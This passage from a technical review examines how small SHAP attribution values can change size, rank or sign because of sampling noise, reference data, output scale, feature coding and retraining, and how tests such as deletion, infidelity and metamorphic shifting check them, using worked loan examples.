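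Ranking small values is much harder. Suppose two features have values of 0.05 and 0.03, and their sampled changes each have a standard deviation of 1.0. Goldwasser and Hooker's formula gives about 19,000 samples per feature to separate them. If the exact values are equal, no number of samples can establish an order.

The guarantees assume that the estimates are independent, normally distributed and correct on average, with known standard errors. Kernel SHAP's estimates aren't fully independent because it uses the same coalitions for every feature. Ranking by magnitude also makes features with exact values near zero look more important than they are. If a feature's exact value is zero and the standard error of its estimate is 0.04, its estimated magnitude averages 0.032. This bias hardly affects features whose values are many standard errors from zero.

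An analyst who keeps sampling until a test succeeds will exceed the stated error rate, because each test is another chance of a false result. Two algorithms in the paper avoid this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. StableSHAP discards the samples for any two features it fails to separate and draws new ones for that pair.

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on 30 inputs from each of five datasets, with 50 runs per input. When they checked existing rankings, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit for every input. But the tests often confirmed very little. On German credit data with a 5% limit, they couldn't verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

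### Attribution separability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much the estimates for different features overlap. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution values. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area that both distributions cover to the area that either covers. Their k-stability score is the size of the largest group of top-ranked features in which every pair has a distance of at least 0.9.

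For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means the averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. With a standard error of 0.04, that is a gap of 0.11, nearly the same as in the simplest rank test. But k-stability describes the overlap without controlling the probability of an error.

SHAP generally scored higher than two other explainers, LIME and DiCE, on four datasets. On two of those datasets, the SHAP values were almost identical in every run. The scores depend on the sampling budget as well as the method, because more samples per run reduce the overlap.

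Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful explainer can get a perfect score. For example, an explainer that always gave three features the values 3, 2 and 1, regardless of the model, would be perfectly separable. A faithful explainer can also score poorly if several features are about equally important.

The distance can be misleading near zero because it also increases when two distributions have the same average but different widths. If one feature gets exactly zero in every run and another's estimates scatter around zero, the distance would indicate almost complete separation, even though the features' exact values are equal.

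### The number of background examples

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested how much the background sample affects SHAP values for a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. For each sample size, they drew 100 backgrounds and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 hospital admissions. The variance of age's SHAP values, summed over all admissions, fell from 153 with 100 background examples to 11 with 1,000. The typical standard deviation therefore fell from about 0.11 to about 0.03, in units of predicted probability.

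These figures could understate the effect on small values because the variance formula uses the absolute size of each SHAP value. A value that alternated between +0.05 and −0.05 would count as perfectly stable.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total magnitude over all admissions and measured how well the rankings agreed. With 1,000 background examples, the least important quarter had the most consistent order, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The most important quarter scored 0.66 and the second quarter 0.48. Low average importance didn't make a variable's rank unstable, but these totals don't measure how often small values change within a single explanation.

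### Explanation multiplicity

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* examines whether repeated SHAP runs give the same explanation for a single prediction. The researchers used four datasets (two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes) and five kinds of model. For each input, they kept the trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times with different random seeds, usually with 100 background examples. They compared all ten pairs of runs.

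The researchers measured disagreement by the straight-line distance between the two sets of SHAP values and by changes in the ranking. To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with two random (null) models. For distances, they used a Dirichlet model, which divides a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with some features getting a larger share on average. For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which generates two random variations of the same ranking, with larger departures from the original being less likely. They varied each model's settings and used the lowest average disagreement as the threshold.

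The explanations looked stable when measured by distance, because the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model in the main comparison. But for an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the difference in the top three features exceeded its threshold in 24% of pairs for the income data, 28% and 49% for the two credit datasets, and 30% for diabetes. On the larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs.

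The measures can disagree because a small change can reorder features with similar values. If two features with values of 0.05 and 0.04 swap values, the explanation changes by a distance of only 0.014. The study's formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125 for ten features, so the swap would count as negligible even though the top feature changed.

Like ERI, the distance measure is too lenient for low-magnitude explanations. If the absolute SHAP values in an explanation add up to 0.05, every sign could reverse and the distance would still not exceed the threshold. The threshold for the top three features is stricter, because replacing one of them is enough to exceed it. The changes in the top feature are stronger evidence of instability because they don't depend on either null model.

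The study gives the most detail on the loan applicant mentioned earlier, whose top features changed between two runs. The model predicts a 94% chance that this applicant is a bad credit risk. Four of the features show how all five runs differed:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 |
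| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

None of these ranges includes zero, so the runs agreed on the direction of each feature's effect but disagreed on its size and rank. The existing credits feature had a value of about 0.004 in at least three runs but 0.084 in another, where it ranked second. Anyone who saw only one of the low-value runs would have dismissed it. This applicant was an extreme case, though. For the typical applicant in the same dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

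Explanations disagreed less with more background examples. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features changed in 49% of pairs with 100 examples and 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, disagreement fell to about zero when the researchers used the full training set as background. On the smaller credit dataset, 9% to 13% of pairs from the neural networks still disagreed with the full background. That dataset has 16 features, so there are 65,536 coalitions, and the explainer used at most 1,024 of them. The seed didn't control which coalitions the explainer drew, so the study can't fully separate the error from sampling coalitions from the error from sampling background examples.

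The researchers also used cluster centres instead of randomly selected background examples. Repeated runs then gave more similar explanations, but these often differed from the explanation based on the full background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of them had a different top three, compared with 6% when the background examples were random. Agreement between runs therefore can't show that a small value is accurate.

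Some explainers also set small values to exactly zero. In a test with 278 features from heart recordings, the researchers limited each explanation to ten non-zero values. Judging by the average overlap between runs, two explanations typically shared only about five of their ten features. With this limit, a zero may mean only that the explainer didn't select the feature in that run.

Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several kinds of model had explanations that varied more for confident ones. The researchers suggest that the SHAP values for confident predictions can be small and close together, so even modest errors change their order.

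### Showing uncertainty to users

If the sign of a SHAP value is uncertain, an explanation can show the uncertainty or make the feature less prominent. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared these approaches in an online experiment and analysed responses from 131 people. Participants used chemical measurements and a model's quality score to decide whether to accept wines. The uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, not from sampling, and the explainers were adapted from methods other than SHAP.

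One version displayed the uncertainty of each feature's attribution. Another suppressed attributions to features with uncertain measurements and shifted the credit to other features, though participants could still view the original values. A third combined the two, and a baseline version did neither.

Displaying the uncertainty without suppression increased the average time per decision from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. It didn't significantly improve decisions, trust or perceived helpfulness compared with the baseline. Suppression alone raised the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15 and increased trust, confidence and perceived helpfulness.

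In interviews with 12 other people, one participant misused an interval that contained zero. She already thought that a wine's low level of vinegar taint should improve its score, but the explanation gave that level an attribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She used the uncertainty to justify treating the attribution as positive.

Suppression can also create misleadingly small values. In one interview, it changed the attribution for alcohol from −6.1 to −0.1. A reader who saw only the second number would think that alcohol hardly affected the model's score. The increase in trust is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues deliberately used only cases in which the model performed well, so they didn't test whether suppression would make people trust a wrong prediction.

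When extra computation doesn't remove sampling error, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends reporting results from several runs, including each feature's median value, its range and how often it appears in the top three. The researchers leave how to communicate this variation to non-experts for future work.

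## Sign changes from reference data, output scale, feature coding and retraining

A small SHAP value can change sign even when the input stays the same and the explainer has no sampling error. This can happen when an analyst retrains the model or changes the reference data, the rule for filling in absent features, the output scale or the coding of a feature.

### Reference data

Suppose the lender first compares the applicant with all past applicants, whose average income is 50, and then with this year's applicants, whose average is 52. Both groups average one late payment.

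| | All past applicants | This year's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SHAP value of income (51) | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| SHAP value of late payments (3) | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Score | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both explanations are exact. An income of 51 is above one group's average and below the other's, and another thousand would add 0.05 to the score in either case. The reversal would be an error if it came from an unrepresentative background sample, but here the lender has deliberately chosen another population. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* notes that changing the background data changes the distribution that the explainer approximates.

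The reference can also be a single input, and Sarpong and Commey list all zeros as a common choice. Compared with someone who has no income and no late payments, the applicant gets +2.55 for income and −1.80 for late payments. Income could never get a negative value in that comparison. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually makes little sense. The lender has to decide which comparison the applicant needs.

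*RelShap* (2026) argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset has a negligible effect when their distributions match, and that the danger is heavily skewed or manipulated reference data. But even a negligible effect can change the sign of a SHAP value close to zero. If income averages 50 in the training data and 50.4 in the full dataset, the SHAP value for an applicant's income of 50.2 changes from +0.01 to −0.01.

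*VARSHAP* reports a sign change between two artificial datasets that differ in how the features relate to the outcome for one group. At the same point, far from that group, one feature's SHAP value was positive with the first dataset and negative with the second. The pattern was similar for the true functions behind the data, so training errors don't explain it. The negative value can be correct because the background that SHAP uses for comparison includes the distant group, although the researchers call the change an inherent flaw.

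### Interventional and conditional values

The rule for filling in absent features can also affect the sign. For a coalition *S*, the two main rules are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here *x*<sub>S</sub> is the known part of the input, *X* is a random background example, and the bar marks the absent features. The interventional rule uses all the background examples, while the conditional rule uses only those that match the known features.

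Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that the conditional rule can give an unused feature a value of either sign. Suppose a malware detector uses a feature *B*, such as the randomness of a file's bytes, and ignores a related feature *R*. Revealing *R* after *B* changes nothing, because *B* already determines the output. Revealing *R* first changes the expected output if *R* carries information about *B*. Each order has a weight of one half, so the value of *R* is

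$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

where *g*(*B*) is the detector's output. The sign depends on whether files with this value of *R* have higher or lower outputs than average.

The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose a simpler model gives a score of 0.05 × income and ignores car ownership. Income averages 50 in two cities, but car owners average 54 in the northern city and 46 in the southern one. For a car owner with an income of 51, the values are:

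| | Northern city | Southern city |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional value of income | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Interventional value of car ownership | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional value of income | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Conditional value of car ownership | +0.10 | −0.10 |

The conditional SHAP value of car ownership changes sign when its correlation with income does. The conditional value of income also changes sign, although the model uses income the same way in both cities. This happens because an income of 51 is above the overall average but below the average for car owners in the northern city.

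Interventional values describe how the model responds when its inputs change, while conditional values describe what each fact would lead someone to expect about the score. The conditional +0.10 is therefore not evidence that the model uses car ownership. Mohseni and colleagues also criticise the interventional rule because it tests the detector on combinations of features that no real file would have.

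Mohseni and colleagues prove that the sign can reverse, but they don't measure how often it does. Their experiments cover correlations between groups of features and the effect of adding exact copies. Under the conditional rule, *m* interchangeable copies each get 1/*m* of the original value. When they added one copy of each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their attribution in a LightGBM model, close to the predicted half. They describe the detector as fixed, but they attribute the results to how the tree software chooses between duplicates when it splits the data. The software makes that choice during training, so the attribution probably moved because a retrained model used the copies.

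### Output scale

A feature can have a positive SHAP value for a predicted probability and a negative one for the log-odds of the same prediction. One cause is the base value, which was 2 in log-odds and 0.741 in probability in the earlier example. If that model has only one feature and an input has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.818, the feature's SHAP value is −0.5 in log-odds and +0.077 in probability.

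*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* shows that a feature's SHAP values in log-odds and probability can have opposite signs even if the base values match. In its model, the log-odds are the sum of two independent, normally distributed features. Suppose both features have a mean of zero, their standard deviations are 2 and 1, and their input values are −0.2 and 2. The first feature's SHAP value is then −0.2 in log-odds but about +0.02 in probability.

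This happens because learning a feature's value also removes uncertainty. Once the explainer fixes the second feature at 2, the log-odds are centred on 2, where the probability curve flattens towards 1. If the first feature is unknown, its low values therefore lower the average probability by more than its high values raise it. Learning that the feature is near its average rules out both extremes, so the average probability rises from about 0.77 to 0.86. This rise outweighs the fall of about 0.04 when the explainer adds the first feature before the second.

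The paper measures how often the signs disagree in simulations of a million inputs. It also considers a third output, the decision to accept or reject.

| Average log-odds | Standard deviations | Log-odds and probability disagree | Probability and decision disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 17.51% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 16.81% |

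When the features vary little, the probability curve is almost straight over the range they cover, so a feature's SHAP values for probability and log-odds almost always have the same sign. When the features vary very widely, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so explaining the probability is much like explaining the decision.

In this model, raising either feature always raises both the log-odds and the probability. The SHAP values have opposite signs because they explain different outputs, not because the feature has opposite effects. The paper recommends explaining the output that the lender uses, such as the decision for a refused applicant or the probability for an estimate of expected defaults.

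### Feature coding

Many systems replace exact numbers with ranges before passing them to a model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how this affects explanations of a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest on US census data, then replaced each age with the midpoint of a range without retraining the forest. The tests used three, five or ten ranges, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel used Kernel SHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people each time, and reran it on the original data to measure the sampling noise.

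With three age ranges of equal width, the SHAP value of age typically changed by 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. That is 59 times the noise, a ratio that is large partly because the noise was only 0.00036. With ten ranges holding roughly equal numbers of observations, the value changed by 0.0009, or 2.4 times the noise.

The ranking of all 12 features barely changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 in every test. But Patel grouped only age into ranges and reported changes in magnitude only for age. With three ranges of equal width, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80% of people. A rank correlation over 12 features can easily stay high when one of them shifts.

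Patel doesn't count sign changes, but wide ranges can easily cause them. Suppose the lender replaces all incomes from 40 to 55 with 47.5, and the average stays at 50. The SHAP value for an income of 51 then changes from +0.05 to −0.125. Ranges also create jumps at their edges. With Patel's widest ranges, the forest receives an age of about 29 for a 41-year-old and about 53.5 for a 42-year-old.

Patel shows that explaining the forest together with the rounding step gives exactly the same Kernel SHAP values as explaining the original forest with rounded ages in both the input and the background. One can therefore describe the change as a new model of exact age or as a new input to the old model, and neither explanation is wrong. Checking the predicted classes would usually not reveal the change. With three ranges of equal width, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, while 94%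 kept their class but had a change in age's SHAP value larger than almost all the noise.

### Equally accurate models

Retraining can produce a model that is just as accurate but gives a feature the opposite effect. Suppose a second loan model has a weight of −0.005 on years at the current address, instead of the earlier +0.005. An applicant with 20 years, 10 more than average, then has a SHAP value of −0.05 for this feature instead of +0.05. This sign change reflects a real difference between the models.

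*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) works out when a feature's sign can reverse among ridge regression models whose loss is within a small margin of the best. Ridge regression is a linear method that penalises large weights. The sign can reverse if the feature's weight in the best model is near zero, especially if the feature varies little in the data. Correlation with another feature makes a reversal more likely, because one weight can rise while the other falls with little effect on the predictions.

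The condition concerns the weight, not the SHAP value. An income of 51 has a small SHAP value because it is close to the average, but that value stays positive in every linear model with the same background data and a positive weight on income. Living at one address for 70 years has a much larger SHAP value, +0.30, but it would become −0.30 in the second model.

Brunet and colleagues then tested logistic regressions and neural networks on three datasets. They made one set of 100 models that differed only in their random training seed, and another set from the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs. For 1,000 people per dataset, they estimated the chance that at least one of the top features would change sign if the lender switched models. They used the same background examples and feature orders for every model, so two identical models would have identical explanations.

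| Dataset | Seed only, top 3 | Seed only, top 5 | Best models, top 3 | Best models, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 2.3% | 9.3% | 36.5% | 54.9% |
| Loan delinquency | 2.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 29.0% |
| Car insurance claims | 0.2% | 0.6% | 13.0% | 23.6% |

The results give some reason to distrust small SHAP values. When only the seed differed, most sign changes affected features outside the top three. But when the models had different designs, one of the top three features changed sign in over a third of the comparisons on the credit card data, so a high rank gave little assurance that a feature's sign would stay the same.

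Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreement may arise because the explanations follow their models closely. They worry about the applicant, who might be told that existing credit lines counted against the application when they would have counted in its favour under an equally good model.

Other research on equally good models measures rankings instead of signs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models that assigned the same classes, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of pairs, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings agreed much more between models of the same type than between models of different types, partly because a linear model cannot represent interactions. The paired models were not identical, since models can assign the same classes but give different scores.

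*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two features are correlated, standard training methods with a random element can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. The proof swaps the roles of the two features in a model. For the lender with two records of the same income, this means moving the weight of 0.05 from the tax return to the bank statement. For an income of 74, the SHAP values for the tax return and bank statement change from +1.2 and 0 to 0 and +1.2, so the ranking reverses but neither value becomes negative.

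### Intervals for tree models

Retraining many models takes time. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how far a SHAP value could move if the training data contained a few more examples. They keep the tree's branches fixed and change only the outputs of its leaves, the groups at the ends of the branches. If *n* of the *N* training examples in a leaf belong to the predicted class, the leaf's output is *n*/*N*. Adding *m* examples of unknown class to the leaf could put its output anywhere between *n*/(*N* + *m*) and (*n* + *m*)/(*N* + *m*).

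With the branches fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. To find the lowest possible value, the algorithm adds the extra examples one at a time, each to the leaf where it could lower the SHAP value the most. It finds the highest value the same way. A milder version averages over random placements of the examples and gives narrower intervals.

Suppose a tree splits applicants once, by income, and each leaf contains ten past applicants and half of the background data. Six of the ten repaid in the higher-income leaf and five of the ten in the other. Income's SHAP value for a higher earner is ½ × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.05. Three extra training examples could move it as low as −0.02 or as high as +0.11, so its sign is uncertain. With 1,000 applicants in each leaf and the same repayment rates, the SHAP value would still be +0.05, but three extra examples could only move it to between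 +0.049 and +0.051, so its sign would stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues report small SHAP values that keep their sign. In a decision tree for diabetes, one patient's blood pressure had a value of +0.003. With two extra examples, the magnitude of that value stayed between 0.002 and 0.004, so it could not have crossed zero. The same patient's glucose level had a value of −0.137, with a magnitude between 0.133 and 0.141. For another patient, the lower limit for blood pressure rounded to 0.000, which leaves the sign in doubt.

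To check the method, they retrained trees and random forests 100 times on resampled data from four datasets: diabetes, breast cancer, radar signals and mortality. For each prediction, they compared the width of each feature's interval with the range of its SHAP values across the retrained models. The average rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for forests. This shows that the intervals help identify which features vary most, but not that they are wide enough to contain the retrained values. Features that the model hardly uses would have narrow intervals and ranges, which could produce much of the correlation.

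An interval that includes zero therefore means that slightly different training data could give a model whose SHAP value has the opposite sign, even when the value for the current tree is exact. Zhu and colleagues offer two ways to rank features by overall importance using these intervals. SHAP-Pess averages the smallest magnitude in each interval, so an interval that includes zero contributes nothing. SHAP-Safe averages the largest magnitude, to avoid discarding a feature that may matter.

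SHAP-Pess and SHAP-Safe were tested on artificial data with 5 informative features and 45 irrelevant ones. A randomly chosen informative feature scored higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one 83% of the time with SHAP-Pess, 82% with ordinary SHAP and 81% with SHAP-Safe. Treating uncertain values as zero therefore hardly improved the ranking.

### Refitting on resampled data

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, do retrain the model. Their method draws a random sample of the data with replacement, fits a new model, and computes SHAP values for the examples left out of the sample. It adds up the absolute values for each feature and repeats the process many times. The score for feature *j* is

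$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

*P*<sub>0j</sub> is the share of runs in which the feature's total is exactly zero, *m*<sub>j</sub> is the median of the other totals, and *s*<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature scores well if the models use it often, give it large values and do so consistently.

The paper tests the method on artificial data with 600 examples and 1,000 features, of which 10 were informative. With either 10 or 1,000 resampled runs, 8 of the 10 informative features ranked in the top 12. The paper reports that a single SHAP run placed only four in the top 12, although its table lists a fifth in twelfth place. The single run also gave the strongest feature a total of zero, which happened in none of the 1,000 resampled runs. That single run was therefore unusually poor, and the typical advantage of resampling may be smaller.

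The simulation also shows why a zero from one model is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant to the outcome. One of the informative features had a total of zero in 37% of the runs. Each zero could be correct for its model, because that model may not have used the feature.

The real datasets were gene measurements from 72 leukaemia patients, descriptions of molecules, Wi-Fi signals for locating people indoors, and small photographs. Three models trained on different splits of the leukaemia data all classified the test patients perfectly, but their top genes differed. Selecting features by RoSHAP generally gave predictions about as good as other selection methods did.

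RoSHAP, like the variance measure in Yuan and colleagues' study, doesn't test whether a sign is reliable. It uses absolute values, so its totals cannot fall below zero and an interval around them cannot show a change of sign.

An analyst can instead keep the signed values for one person and count how many refitted models give a positive value. For the photographs, Xiang and colleagues do map the median signed value and its spread over 50 refitted models. In one picture of a ship, the largest positive value was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. If income's SHAP value were positive in only 60% of refitted loan models, the training data would not determine its sign. The +0.05 from the lender's current model could still be exactly right for that model.

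## Checking small values against the model's behaviour

Anyone who can run the model can check a small SHAP value by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes. The result depends on what replaces the feature's value and on whether other features with small SHAP values are changed at the same time.

### Changing the low-scoring features

A SHAP value compares the input with the background data, so the replacement values should come from that data too. For the loan applicant with an income of 51 and three late payments, replacing the income with each background income in turn lowers the score from −0.25 to an average of −0.30. This fall of 0.05 matches income's SHAP value. Individual replacements can have much larger effects. An income of 20, for example, lowers the score by 1.55. Such effects are consistent with income's small SHAP value, but they show that the small value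 doesn't mean the model hardly uses income.

It therefore helps to record both the average change and its spread, which separate zeros that look identical in an explanation:

| Feature | SHAP value | Average fall in output | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe size, which the model ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An income of 50, the average | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Feature A, whose contributions cancel | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

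Feature A comes from the earlier two-feature example, where replacing it lowers the output from 1 to 0 half the time.

Changing one feature at a time can miss joint effects. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two independent features equals 1, and each equals 1 in 90% of the background data. For an input where both equal 1, the base value is 0.99 and each feature has a SHAP value of 0.005. Setting either feature to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The small values are correct, because only 1% of the background combinations give an output of 0. They would still mislead someone who assumed that two features with small values must have little effect together.

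Changing features only as a group can also hide an effect. In the example with feature A, replacing both features gives an average output of 1, the base value, which equals the prediction, so the test shows no change. An analyst therefore needs to test features both individually and together. Twenty low-scoring features form 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so a practical check would change each feature alone, then the whole group, then a random selection of subsets.

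*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to score features in groups. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed in those cases.

### Deletion, correlation and infidelity

Researchers usually condense such tests into a single score. One approach resets features to a baseline one after another, from the smallest SHAP value to the largest. If the small values are right, the output should stay close to the original prediction until the important features are reset. For the loan applicant, resetting income to its average moves the score from −0.25 to −0.30, and then resetting late payments moves it to 0.90. The average distance from the original score over the two steps is 0.60. Resetting late payments first raises that average to 1.175, so the test supports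 the ranking. But the test uses only the ranking, so it can't show whether a value of 0.05 should have been 0.5.

Other scores use the values themselves. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. They choose random sets of features of a fixed size, reset each set to a baseline, and compare the fall in output with the sum of the set's attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the squared gap between the same two quantities in its simplest form:

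$$\text{faithfulness}=\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\Delta_S\Bigr)\qquad\qquad\text{infidelity}=\operatorname{mean}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\Delta_S\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *S* is a set of features, φ<sub>i</sub> is the attribution of feature *i*, and Δ<sub>S</sub> is the prediction minus the output after resetting the features in *S*.

This example uses the loan model with years at the current address included, and an applicant with an income of 51, three late payments and 20 years at one address. The table shows the results of resetting one feature at a time to its average and scoring four explanations, of which only the first is correct.

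| Explanation | Income | Late payments | Years at address | Correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP values | +0.05 | −1.20 | +0.05 | 1.000 | 0 |
| All values multiplied by 0.01 | +0.0005 | −0.012 | +0.0005 | 1.000 | 0.472 |
| Income's sign reversed | −0.05 | −1.20 | +0.05 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Late payments 10% too small | +0.05 | −1.08 | +0.05 | 1.000 | 0.005 |

Multiplying every SHAP value by 0.01 makes them all look negligible but leaves the correlation perfect, so a high correlation can't confirm that small values ought to be small. Infidelity does detect the change of scale, but the feature with the largest value dominates it. For example, reversing the sign of income's value raises infidelity less than a 10% error in the value for late payments does.

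An analyst can check the small values by computing infidelity over the low-scoring features alone and comparing it with the infidelity of an explanation that gives them all zero. For income and years at the address, the all-zero explanation scores 0.0025. The explanation with income's sign reversed scores 0.005, so it describes these two features worse than the all-zero explanation does. This comparison also doesn't depend on the units of the model's output, whereas multiplying the output by 100 multiplies the infidelity score itself by 10,000.

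Exact SHAP values can have high infidelity when the model contains interactions. In the example with feature A, replacing either feature with background values lowers the output by 0.5 on average, but both SHAP values are zero, so the infidelity is 0.25. No other pair of values that obeys the sum rule has lower infidelity, because the two values must add up to zero, and raising one towards 0.5 moves the other further from 0.5. The infidelity comes from describing this model with one number per feature, so a more accurate explainer would not lower it.

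### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

Replacing a feature's value can create an input that could never occur. In the rooftop solar data, the panel voltage and the voltage difference always add up to about 233 volts, and replacing only one of them breaks this relationship. If the classifier's output then changes, the impossible reading may be the cause, so the change is poor evidence of how the classifier behaves on real readings. Interventional SHAP values average over the same kind of impossible readings. A test with the same replacements can therefore check whether the values describe the model, but not whether they describe its behaviour on realistic inputs.

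In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this, called remove and retrain (ROAR). It deletes the highest-scoring features from every example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Many popular explanation methods did no better than deleting features at random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute much of this result to the order of deletion. ROAR starts with the highest positive score, so features with large negative scores stay in the data. For the loan applicant, it would delete income, at +0.05, before late payments, at −1.2. The new model could then use late payments to predict almost as well as before.

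Cai and colleagues show that a feature can get a negative score even when it supports the predicted class. Suppose an image classifier is split evenly between "kite" and one other class, and a feature adds 0.5 to the raw score for "kite" but 2 to the score for the other class. Although the feature supports "kite", it lowers the probability of "kite" from 50% to 18%. In one of their images, parts of the kite itself had negative scores and remained visible after ROAR had deleted 90% of the picture. When they instead deleted features by the magnitude of their scores, accuracy after retraining was 6% lower than after random deletion, as expected if the explainer finds useful features.

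Deleting features by magnitude still gives misleading results for small values, because a low-scoring feature may duplicate a high-scoring one. In the earlier example, the lender has two records of the same income, and its model gives a weight of 0.05 to the tax return and zero to the bank statement. If the test deletes the tax return, the retrained model can use the bank statement instead and lose no accuracy. The explanation would appear to have given a high score to an unimportant feature and a score of zero to an important one, although both values were correct for the original model.

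Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features and delete the rest. They also propose adjusting only the model's final layer, which keeps the test closer to the original model and makes it about 100 times faster. This version tests whether the selected features are enough for a good prediction, but it gives little information about whether any particular small value is right.

### Shifting features in housing and wine models

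In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) test low-scoring features without retraining. They use metamorphic testing, a software technique for cases where nobody knows the correct output. Testers change the inputs and check whether the outputs change as expected. The main expectations here are that shifting a high-scoring feature will move the prediction more than shifting a low-scoring one, and that shifting a feature scored near zero will barely move it.

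The researchers trained 85 models on each of two datasets, one of Californian house prices and one of red wine quality. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine, all of them boosted trees or forests. These are the results for SHAP:

| Measure | Housing | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs where shifting the top feature did not move the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 26% |
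| Rank correlation between a feature's magnitude and its effect | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Low-scoring features whose shift changed the prediction or the explanation beyond a tolerance | 33% | 28% |
| Inputs where the effects of the top two features were out of proportion to their SHAP values | 51% | 70% |

Random scores would give a correlation of about zero, so the SHAP rankings did contain information about the models' sensitivity. But around three in ten low-scoring features failed the test designed for them. LIME, an explainer that fits a simple model around each input, had similar failure rates of 30% and 26%. These rates are hard to interpret because a feature fails if either the prediction or the explanation changes. Some features may have failed because shifting them rearranged the SHAP values, even though it barely affected the prediction.

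Correct SHAP values can also fail these tests. Spieker and colleagues measure every feature in standard deviations and shift each by the same amount. In the loan model, a shift of one standard deviation changes the score by 1.0 for income and 0.6 for late payments. Income therefore has the larger effect in the test, but its SHAP value is much smaller than that of late payments because this applicant's income is near average. The exact explanation of a simple linear model would thus fail both the comparison of top and bottom features and the comparison of proportions. The researchers acknowledge that a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is at fault, and suggest that low-ranking features may matter through interactions.

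### Steering a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests SHAP by intervening inside the language model GPT-2 Small. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of the model's internal activations as a combination of a few of its 32,768 learned directions. The researchers trained two classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. They computed SHAP values for the probes and averaged them over 2,000 reviews.

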